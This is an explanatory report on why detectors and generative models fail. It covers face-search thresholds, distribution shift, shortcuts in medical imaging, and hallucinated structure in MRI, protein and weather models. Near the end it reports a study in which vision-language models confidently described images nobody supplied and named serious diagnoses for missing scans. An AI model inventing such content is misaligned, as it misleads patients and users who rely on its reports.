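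These studies undermine the limit of three contributors as a general rule. They also suggest that the 20% limit used the wrong quantity, since a tenth of a large DNA sample can contain more DNA than a third of a small one. But the 2,825 mixtures average only about 91 per laboratory, and they varied in number of people, proportions, amount of DNA and type of equipment. Any one laboratory must therefore have tested many combinations of these conditions with very few samples. Developers also remained closely involved in the work.

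A draft NIST review of methods for interpreting DNA mixtures concluded in June 2021 that too little validation data was public for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), appeared that December after two rounds of public comment. It collects 20 published comparisons of different programs and discusses how much the likelihood ratios assigned to a single sample can vary. For future work, it covers tests on samples like those in real cases, and the data and details that an independent assessment would require. It separately addresses how the DNA got where it was found, which likelihood ratios of this kind can't show. Modern methods can produce a profile from a few skin cells, and a person's cells can reach an object that the person never touched.

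So the council's figures have aged better as a method than as limits. A laboratory that has tested five-person mixtures, with similar amounts of DNA on its own equipment, has grounds for reporting on a five-person mixture. A laboratory that has tested only three-person mixtures does not acquire those grounds because another one did the work. (What courts require, and how a user can test a detector locally, are separate matters.)

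### Settings in face search

The dispute over DNA was about which inputs the tests had covered. In face search, error rates also depend heavily on settings the user controls, above all the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory measured the following rates for the software police now use, with about 180,000 photographs in the database.

| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white women |
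|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 let the software find an extra 1.6% of the people in the database but made false positives more than ten times as common. The threshold also affected the gap between groups. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found only 83% of the Black men in the database, compared with 99% of the Asian men. At 0.80 it found between 98.6% and 99.6% of the people in each of the six groups by ethnicity and sex. Raising the threshold therefore removed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in how many people the software found, so a figure for the software's bias means little unless the threshold is given too.

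Database size is easier to overlook, but every additional photograph is another chance for a false match. If each comparison has a small probability f of producing a false match, and comparisons are independent, a search of N photographs produces at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. As long as this probability is small, it is close to N × f, so a database ten times larger gives about ten times as many false positives.

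The live face recognition test relied on this rule. The National Physical Laboratory ran the software with a watchlist of 180,000 faces and found a false alert rate of 0.17% at a threshold of 55. From this it calculated rates of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for one of 1,800, sizes closer to those the police might use. About 38,000 people walked past the cameras in Oxford Street on one of the filming days. In a crowd of that size, we would expect around seven false alerts with the 18,000-face watchlist and probably one or none with the 1,800-face watchlist. At a threshold of 45, the 18,000-face watchlist would produce about 46. These figures are calculated from a single run on volunteers, and the weather was bright on all five filming days.

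Scaling up to a larger database is much riskier. The Home Office says that police can search about 19 million photographs in the national database, over 100 times as many as in the laboratory's test. At a threshold of 0.8, simple multiplication gives an impossible false positive rate of 285%. The full formula gives 94%, which means that almost every search for someone not in the database would return at least one wrong face.

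Actual use doesn't fit that prediction. At the police's operational setting, the system finds over 99% of people who are in the database, which on the laboratory's figures implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At that threshold, nearly every search should return somebody, whether or not the person sought is in the database. Yet before the police briefly raised the threshold in 2024, only 56% of searches produced a potential match, according to documents seen by Liberty Investigates. Perhaps blurred pictures get lower scores, or officers discarded poor candidates before the matches were counted. The formula may also be wrong, because it assumes everyone is equally easy to confuse with a stranger, and the real database has a different mix of people from the test, which used equal numbers from six groups. Without a test on a full-size database, we can't tell which explanation is right,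 so the false positive rate for real searches is unknown.

The make-up of the database can also distort comparisons between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with 858,098 search photographs and a database of nearly 350,000 people. Its examples include a false positive rate for East Asian women about 200 times the rate for East European women, a rate for West African women about 19 times as high, and a case in which no group's rate was more than three times as high. NIST warns that these figures partly reflect how many people of each group are in the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are with people of the same sex and region, we can roughly correct for this by dividing each ratio by the group's size relative to East European women. The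 200 then falls to about 60 and the 19 rises to about 50, so most of the tenfold difference between East Asian and West African women came from their numbers in the database. Both groups' rates are still very high compared with the rate for East European women, but the threefold case shows that the technology does not inevitably produce such large gaps.

The size of a test can also affect how testers describe a gap between groups. The laboratory calls live face recognition software equitable at a given threshold if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, or are too small to matter to the people concerned. At a threshold of 55, the false alert rate was 0.54% for Black subjects and zero for white subjects, but only three people were affected, so the difference was not significant and the software passed. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant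 difference. At a threshold of 50, there were more alerts to count, and the differences became significant. The expected false alert rate for Black women at that threshold, with an 18,000-face watchlist, was about 1 in 375, while police guidance suggests staying below 1 in 1,000.

Investigators have less control over image quality than over any other setting, because they must use whatever picture the camera took. Grother, of NIST, describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition should work, with limits on head angle, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and anything covering the face. One version allows the head to turn only 5 degrees to either side. Current algorithms can identify people in photographs far outside these limits. Grother put a 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people. In 2026, algorithms returned it as the top match, with a high score, for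 a photograph of Grother taken with the head turned 90 degrees.

That impressive demonstration involved someone who was in the database, so it cannot show how often the same algorithms would falsely match someone who wasn't. Grother warns that false matches become more common outside the envelope. A picture of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a photograph of a different person, whereas in the National Physical Laboratory's photographs the eyes alone were about 200 pixels apart. Turning the head increases both false matches and misses. Raising the threshold normally reduces false matches but increases misses. If both have already risen, a police force can restore its old false positive rate only by missing even more people, and it would need a calibration set of equally bad pictures to find the right threshold.

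## Why inputs outside the tested range cause confident false alarms

Detectors' scores often stay extreme as inputs become less familiar, so users can't rely on a middling score to warn them of an unfamiliar input. This happens partly because of the arithmetic that turns scores into confidences and partly because of what models learn in training.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

After a test, the inputs, the prevalence or the relation between input and answer may change.

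At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the emergency department's X-ray machines came from a different manufacturer than those on the wards, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, who reported this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), noticed it only when they looked through the images. A detector tested only on ward images would have received a new kind of input in the same hospital's emergency department.

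How often an alarm is correct depends on prevalence. In the same study, Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images showed pneumonia, and tested it at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% did. They set a separate threshold for each hospital to catch 95% of cases. The false positive rate was about 75% at the NIH and 79% at Mount Sinai, but the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) was 1.5% at the NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai. The improvement must be due entirely to the higher prevalence, since the false positive rate was slightly worse at Mount Sinai.

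Grote and colleagues give COVID-19 as an example of a change in the relation between input and answer. As the virus mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. The relation also changes when people define the answer differently. Some of the pneumonia recorded at Mount Sinai may have come from labelling, because an X-ray there counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

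It can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, the second of which ran eleven months later than the first. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the ranking measure Wu and Zhang used for their criminal-face network, was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. A change in prevalence alone would not lower the AUC, because it always compares one patient who has the disease with one who does not. The virus, the patients or the equipment may have changed, or the original split of the data may have favored the detector by chance.

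### Forced choice

Many classifiers compute a score for each class they know and turn the scores into confidences with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = e^(score of class k) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The classifier's confidences always add up to 1, so it cannot report that an input belongs to none of its classes. The confidences depend only on the gaps between the class scores. Scores of 20, 15 and 14 give 99% confidence in the top class, and so do scores of −20, −25 and −26. Low scores for every class might have indicated that the input matched none of them well, but converting the scores to confidences removes that information.

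In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it other pictures. Its average confidence in its top choice was 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on random noise. Confidence split evenly among the ten digits would be 10% each. With the confidence threshold set so that 95% of digits passed, 37% of letters also passed.

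An "absent" class doesn't reliably protect a detector from this problem. "No pneumonia" is the right answer for an X-ray of a knee, but the model learned that class from chest X-rays, so its boundary only separates chests with pneumonia from chests without it. The knee will fall on one side of that boundary more or less by accident. Developers can add knees to the "absent" examples, but they can't add every kind of picture that someone might submit.

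### Confidence far from the data

A very simple detector shows how confidence can grow where there are no data. It takes one measurement, x, computes a score of 2x and converts the score into a probability with the logistic function:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2x))

Suppose every training example had an x between −1 and 1. Over that range the output runs from 0.12 to 0.88, so the detector is never more than 88% confident that the target is present. At x = 5 the output is 0.99995. That near-certainty comes only from extending a straight line beyond the training data. The true relation might flatten or reverse beyond x = 1, and no training example could have shown this.

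Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, a large family of neural networks, behave in the same way. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has four steps.

1. Each unit is linear on either side of zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.
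2. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and come back to it, so αx eventually stays in a single region for good.
3. In that region, the score of class k is α × sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ are fixed numbers.
4. The class with the largest sₖ pulls ahead. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its softmax confidence approaches 100%.

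The theorem has three conditions. The network must be piecewise linear, which allows the usual convolution and pooling layers but not the smoother units in many newer models. No two classes may have the same linear part in a region, though Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break this rule. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, which photographs can't do because pixel values have a maximum.

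The limit on brightness gave little protection. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until each of four networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of between 1.5 and 28. They then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, and at least 98.7% of the pictures still received more than 95% confidence. The pictures were artificial and chosen to provoke the problem.

The effect is not inevitable. Hein and colleagues also proved that in an older design, the radial basis function network, confidence approaches an even split between the classes far from the training examples, because each score depends on the distance to them. When they trained their digit network to give low confidence on noise, its confidence on noise fell to 10%, but its confidence on letters fell only from 82% to 75%. Letters are the more realistic test, since a detector in use will receive inputs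 similar to its training data more often than pure noise.

Extrapolation explains why a wrong output can look certain, but not why it would be a false alarm. At x = −5, the simple detector outputs 0.00005, which indicates equally high confidence that the target is absent.

### Shortcuts

A model is more likely to raise false alarms when it relies on a feature that can occur without the target. Such a feature is called a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier detector by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them.

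Zech and colleagues found that a model could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. They trained a model on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same pool and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where this shortcut can't help, the model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. It could use the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image were also enough.

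They then varied the link between hospital and disease while keeping the total number of cases the same. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the pool and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the pool and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but they provide no evidence that the higher AUC on the pool meant a better detector.

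During the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors the same way, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The detectors lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the estimated odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect.

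DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the gap arose from how the positive images were chosen. Published X-rays may be more likely to show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. When they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained.

Testing a detector at another hospital will not expose every shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays in both collections, so if men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both, a detector could use sex to predict the disease and still pass the test.

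However, a model that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use that information for diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model for tissue slides. When Zhang removed most of the hospital information from UNI's features, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. So the near-perfect identification of hospitals in 2018 was weaker evidence of a shortcut than the experiment that varied the pneumonia rates.

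Newer X-ray models still show signs of the problem. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a single disease to an X-ray without one. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others, and two large general-purpose models tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever disease the researchers added. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because diseases occur together, and the software may have altered more than its makers intended. But adding fluid in the lungs also changed the hernia scores, even though such fluid gives little reason to suspect a hernia.

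Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 collection compiled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences, though they may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

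Developers who choose the model with the best test score may be choosing one that relies on shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares standard training with a method that tries to keep only the cues that work across several training settings. In each of nine text-classification experiments, standard training was more accurate within the tested range, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but less accurate when the researchers reversed the shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

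### Models with equal test scores

Underspecification is harder to notice because, unlike in those experiments, the models have nearly the same test scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Their average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on pixelated ones.

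They repeated the exercise with ten detectors of diabetic eye disease. Two of these had nearly identical calibration for the four camera types used in training, so a given score corresponded to about the same frequency of disease in both. Their calibration differed markedly for a fifth camera type. The new camera's set had only 287 images, but the detectors' AUCs varied more on it than chance would easily explain.

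The training data didn't determine how the detectors should treat images from the fifth camera, so their behavior on those images depended on the random starting values. A hospital that installs a retrained version of its detector could therefore get a different false positive rate on unfamiliar scans, even if the developer used the same data and reports the same test results.

### When accuracy carries over

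There is substantial evidence that a model's performance outside the tested range can be predicted from its performance inside it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies rose together almost perfectly. On satellite images from later years, for example, a straight line on a suitably transformed scale accounted for 98% of the variation between models. If this held generally, a buyer could choose the detector with the best test score and expect it to be the best elsewhere too.

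But such a line predicts which model will do better, and the buyer also needs to know how often that model will be wrong. In these experiments, accuracy could still fall substantially when the data shifted. Accuracy also counts false alarms and misses together, so it can stay the same when one rises and the other falls.

One of the clearest exceptions to this pattern comes from medicine. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides, then tested them on slides from a new hospital that used different staining and imaging. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones.

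Averages can hide further exceptions to the pattern that models with higher accuracy inside the tested range also have higher accuracy outside it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks and found groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy inside the range had lower accuracy outside it. Some of these groups contained more than half of the shifted data. Because such a search could simply collect the hardest examples, the researchers separated out the most frequently misclassified ones, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The results don't show how often a hospital or school would encounter such a group.

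Whether higher accuracy inside the tested range goes with higher accuracy outside it also depends on the benchmark. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this pattern appears because popular benchmarks leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports experiments that included such changes by varying the link between a text's source and its label. Accuracy on the worst-served group in familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on the worst-served group in shifted data, but the size of the change in the link did. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that label errors combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the pattern, so that higher accuracy inside the range goes with lower accuracy outside it.

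A good test score is therefore most useful when the new data resemble the old and the model's cues are still linked to the answer in the same way. Those links may weaken or reverse when a detector moves to a hospital with different equipment and patients.

### What decides between false alarms and misses

A shift in the inputs causes false alarms if it raises scores above the threshold for inputs that don't contain the target. It causes missed detections if it lowers scores below the threshold for inputs that do.

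A small shift in scores can cause many more false positives. Suppose the scores of target-free inputs follow a bell curve, and the threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%. If a new camera raises all those scores by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 9%, and if it raises them by two, the rate rises to 37%. If the camera instead lowers them by one standard deviation, the rate falls to 0.04%, and users may think the detector has improved. They would have to check the true positive rate to find out whether the detector now misses more targets.

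The same shortcut can cause both missed cases and false alarms. Zech and colleagues warn that a detector that relies on chest drains could miss a collapsed lung in the emergency department, where new patients don't have a drain yet. On a ward, it could raise a false alarm for a patient whose lung has recovered but whose drain is still in place. A pneumonia detector that gives higher scores to images from portable scanners would raise more false alarms if a hospital began using those scanners for healthier patients.

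In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) studied how AI-art detectors perform when only the targets change. They trained five detectors to distinguish human art from pictures by two older image generators. They then tested the detectors, with the same thresholds, on 10,000 pictures from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 10,000 human artworks kept out of training.

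| Network used in the detector | False positive rate, original test | False positive rate, new test | AI pictures missed, original test | AI pictures missed, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 43% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 54% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 53% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.7% | 8.2% | 7.1% | 58% |

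The false positive rates barely moved because the human art in the new test came from the same collection as the human art used in training. The new generator's pictures lacked some of the cues that the detectors had relied on, so the detectors gave these pictures lower scores and classified about half of them as human. The best detector's scores still separated AI pictures from human art well, with an AUC of 0.966 on the new test, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the AI pictures but also caused more false alarms.

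Thakur and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that raised one detector's score. They chose ten false alarms, the highest-scoring human-made picture in each of ten styles. Many of these maps centred on faces, facial outlines or the edges of frames. Faces and frame edges had also stood out in some AI pictures that the detector caught, so the detector may have relied on the same cues in both. Ten extreme cases cannot establish what causes most of its false alarms.

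The rates of 0.2% to 8.2% also don't measure how these detectors would treat an unfamiliar kind of human art. Finding out would require running them on human work from outside the collection, such as children's drawings or digital paintings, and counting how many pieces they flag.

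## How models add structure that is not in the data

A detector can raise a false alarm about an accurate image, but other models produce the image itself. If such a model adds an artifact, like the gun barrel in the sharpened video frame, everyone who checks the image afterwards will see it too. Researchers often call these artifacts hallucinations, which *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* defines as artifacts that come from a learned component rather than the data.

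### Filling in an incomplete measurement

An MRI scanner measures wave patterns across a whole slice of tissue, and a computer reconstructs the image from those measurements. Hospitals can shorten a scan by skipping some of them. As *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains, the remaining measurements generally fit more than one image, even if they contain no noise, so the computer also needs assumptions about what such images look like. Engineers wrote down these assumptions for older methods, while newer methods learn them from past scans.

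Suppose a scanner measures only the total brightness of two neighbouring points, and the total is 12. The points could be (6, 6), (10, 2), or any other pair that adds up to 12. If the two points were nearly always equal in the training scans, the model will return (6, 6). A patient with a bright lesion at the first point, whose true values are (10, 2), will get a healthy-looking image. Now suppose the training scans came from a cancer clinic, where most scans with this total had a lesion at the first point. The model will return (10, 2), and a healthy patient will appear to have a lesion. Both images add up to 12, so checking them against the measurement would not reveal either mistake.

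The kind of model affects what the mistake looks like. Suppose 90% of the training scans with a total of 12 had the values (6, 6) and 10% had (10, 2). A model trained to minimise the average squared error returns the average, (6.4, 5.6), which looks like a faint smudge. A generative model, which samples one image from the range it has learned, returns (6, 6) in about 90% of runs and (10, 2), which looks like a crisp lesion, in the rest. A radiologist would have no reason to distrust the lesion, though they might distrust the smudge.

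### Tests on medical scans

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT. It compared them with older methods based on fixed mathematical assumptions, to check that any failure came from the network rather than the difficulty of the problem.

In one test, a program searched for nearly invisible changes to a scan that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. For several networks it found changes that caused severe artifacts, some of them hard to recognise as false, while the older methods still produced good images. In another test, the researchers added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses erased them all. An MRI network called Deep MRI preserved them, although it had never been trained on symbols either. However, it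 was among the networks most affected by the nearly invisible changes. The researchers also gave the networks more measurements than they had been trained to use. Image quality got worse for three of the networks, although more measurements should have improved it.

Searching for harmful changes shows that artifacts can occur but doesn't measure how often they do, and Antun and colleagues accept that they may be rare. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* also cites work by Darestani and colleagues, who found that traditional methods are sensitive to the same problems and that networks are more robust. This finding weakens the comparison with older methods, but the erased symbols are still worrying because they disappeared without anyone searching for a special disturbance.

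*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes a more realistic test. The organisers took complete brain scans, removed three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements, and asked teams to reconstruct the images. Six radiologists then compared the finalists' images with the complete scans and judged how well they showed disease. Muckley and colleagues list hallucinations among the problems they found. In the previous year's challenge, on knees, every entry had begun to miss signs of disease when seven eighths of the data were missing. A reconstruction model's operating regime therefore includes the share of data removed. It also includes the make of scanner, since the performance of models trained on Siemens scans varied widely between GE and Philips scans.

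*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two examples of reconstruction errors from earlier research. One reconstruction added a fold to an image of a brain, and the other removed the evidence of torn cartilage from an image of a knee.

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *DM4CT* (2026), a benchmark of such models for CT, warns that they may fill gaps with content that the measurements do not support. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes a method that compares a reconstruction with a full scan, patch by patch. The researchers applied it to an image that a leading model had reconstructed from only 36 X-ray views. The method flagged nothing until they used smaller patches and required agreement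 on finer detail. It then flagged several regions, and a medical officer helped them confirm false dark bands and anomalies in the bowel. These errors were hard to see without the full scan alongside, and a hospital that takes a shortened scan has no full scan to compare. Because this test used a single image, it can't show how common such errors are.

To test methods for finding artifacts, researchers need images in which they know where the artifacts are. *HalluGen* (2025) supplies these by inserting one to three false patches into reconstructions of 1,450 MRI slices. A method that finds inserted patches may still miss artifacts that arise on their own, if the two look different.

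### Einstein from noise

Older methods can also produce an expected pattern that is not in the data. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers photograph frozen molecules, but each picture is so noisy that they must average many of them. They first align the pictures, often by matching each one to a template of the expected shape. If the template is a portrait of Einstein, the average looks like the portrait even when the pictures contain only noise.

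For each noisy picture, the program tries many positions and keeps the one that matches the template best. By luck, the best match looks very slightly like Einstein. Suppose this resemblance is a tenth as strong as the noise. Averaging 10,000 pictures reduces the noise to a hundredth of its strength, because random variations cancel out. The resemblance is the same in every picture, so it doesn't cancel out and ends up ten times as strong as the remaining noise. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) confirms that the average looks more like the template as the number of pictures grows, which makes the artifact more convincing.

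Selecting image patches can cause the same problem. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that a program will find structure in images of pure noise if it selects the patches most similar to a template.

None of this requires a trained network. The advantage of the older method is that researchers know the template, so they can replace Einstein with another face and see whether the result changes. A trained model has no single template that its users could swap.

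### False order in proteins

AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no stable shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these as loose ribbons. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report that AlphaFold 3, which uses a diffusion model, can produce plausible-looking structure in these regions. They reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold predictions that show disordered regions as loose ribbons to the training data.

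AlphaFold also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Researchers usually treat scores above 70 as confident and scores below 50 as very low. According to Abramson and colleagues, false structure typically gets a very low score. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that AlphaFold 2's score distinguished disordered from ordered amino acids well, with an AUC of 0.897.

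But the score misses some kinds of false structure. *Zinc-Induced Folding and Solution Structure of the Eponymous Novel Zinc Finger* describes a test of AlphaFold 3 on random sequences, which are unlikely to fold into a stable shape. Those longer than 100 amino acids mostly scored below 50, as they should. The researchers then made 25 random sequences of 27 amino acids, with the same numbers of two zinc-binding amino acids as a real protein fragment. Of these, 22 scored above 70, including four above 90, about as high as the real fragment. Nobody made the random proteins to see whether they fold, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them did.

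AlphaFold 2 can also predict unrealistic structures for repetitive sequences. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* (Pratt, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) tested 78 proteins made by repeating random sequences ten times. AlphaFold 2 folded 32 of them into a regular coil called a β-solenoid, and 16 of those predictions had confidence scores above 80. Some had negative charges stacked inside the protein, where they would repel one another. AlphaFold 3 predicted more coils, 44, but only two scored above 80, so its confidence score was a better warning.

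The rate of false order in natural proteins is harder to determine. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 72 highly disordered proteins with experimental records and classed 22% of amino acids as hallucinations. That figure is too broad to be a rate of false order because it also includes ordered amino acids that scored below 70, and a low score may only mean that the model's prediction is uncertain. They also found that repeated runs with different random starting values gave nearly the same scores, so running AlphaFold 3 again would probably not expose its mistakes.

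A confident prediction of structure in a disordered region can also be partly right. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* found that AlphaFold gave confident scores to 14.3% of the human amino acids that another program predicted to be disordered. Some disordered regions fold under particular conditions, such as when they bind to another molecule. AlphaFold may be predicting that folded shape, but a biologist would be wrong to take it as permanent.

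*Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) introduced a separate score based on how tightly a protein is packed. In about 16% of AlphaFold 2's predictions for human proteins, at least a tenth of the amino acids had a confident pLDDT but a poor packing score. Many of these were in long, bent helices, and standard quality checks largely missed such structures because each small piece looked normal. But the 16% figure is based on disagreement between the two scores, and Sarti and Cazals could not calculate the accuracy of theirs because they lacked fully reliable answers to test it against.

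### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

If a scanner measured nothing, a reconstruction could come only from the training data. Similarly, vision-language models, which take both images and text, can describe images that users haven't supplied. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories. The models it tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

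The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. It sometimes answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore be wrongly told they have skin cancer.

On six benchmarks, models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Many of the questions may be easy to guess, so this doesn't prove that models ignore images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark, which is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model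 used the image, and therefore compares the answers given with and without it.

Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that a new training method, tried on ten models, cut the rate of unsupported answers about blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped describing blank images altogether. They still made mistakes when given a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray, and refused to answer some questions about valid images.

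### Whether scientists can manage such errors

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) argues that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from generative models even though the models will always produce some false structure. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and no training set could settle the right output for all of them. But scientists can build a workflow around the model that uses their knowledge of the subject to discard or qualify doubtful results. AlphaFold 3, for example, generates several candidate structures and ranks them, penalizing overlapping atoms. Its pLDDT scores then flag the less reliable parts of the top-ranked structure.

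Rathkopf's other example is SEEDS, a diffusion model that expands a few conventional weather forecasts into a large set, typically 512. One physically impossible forecast makes little difference to the whole set, as long as such errors are rare and don't resemble one another.

This is less reassuring for rare events, which are one of the main reasons to produce so many forecasts. If the true chance of a cyclone is 1%, about five of the 512 forecasts should contain one. If five more contained false cyclones, the estimate would double. The developers of SEEDS check its probabilities against past weather, and Rathkopf counts this check as part of the workflow, but there are few past cases of rare events to check against.

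The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which opaque networks don't reveal. Rathkopf replies that knowing the conditions under which errors occur, along with independent knowledge of the subject, is enough. That seems right, but it means researchers also need to know the conditions under which the safeguards work. The short random proteins show that pLDDT can fail to warn of errors on some inputs.

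Rathkopf accepts that the approach only works where scientists already know a lot about the subject. Medical diagnosis may still be a hard case. A radiologist can use knowledge of anatomy to reject a scan that shows two hearts, but not one that shows a small tumour, because real patients have small tumours.

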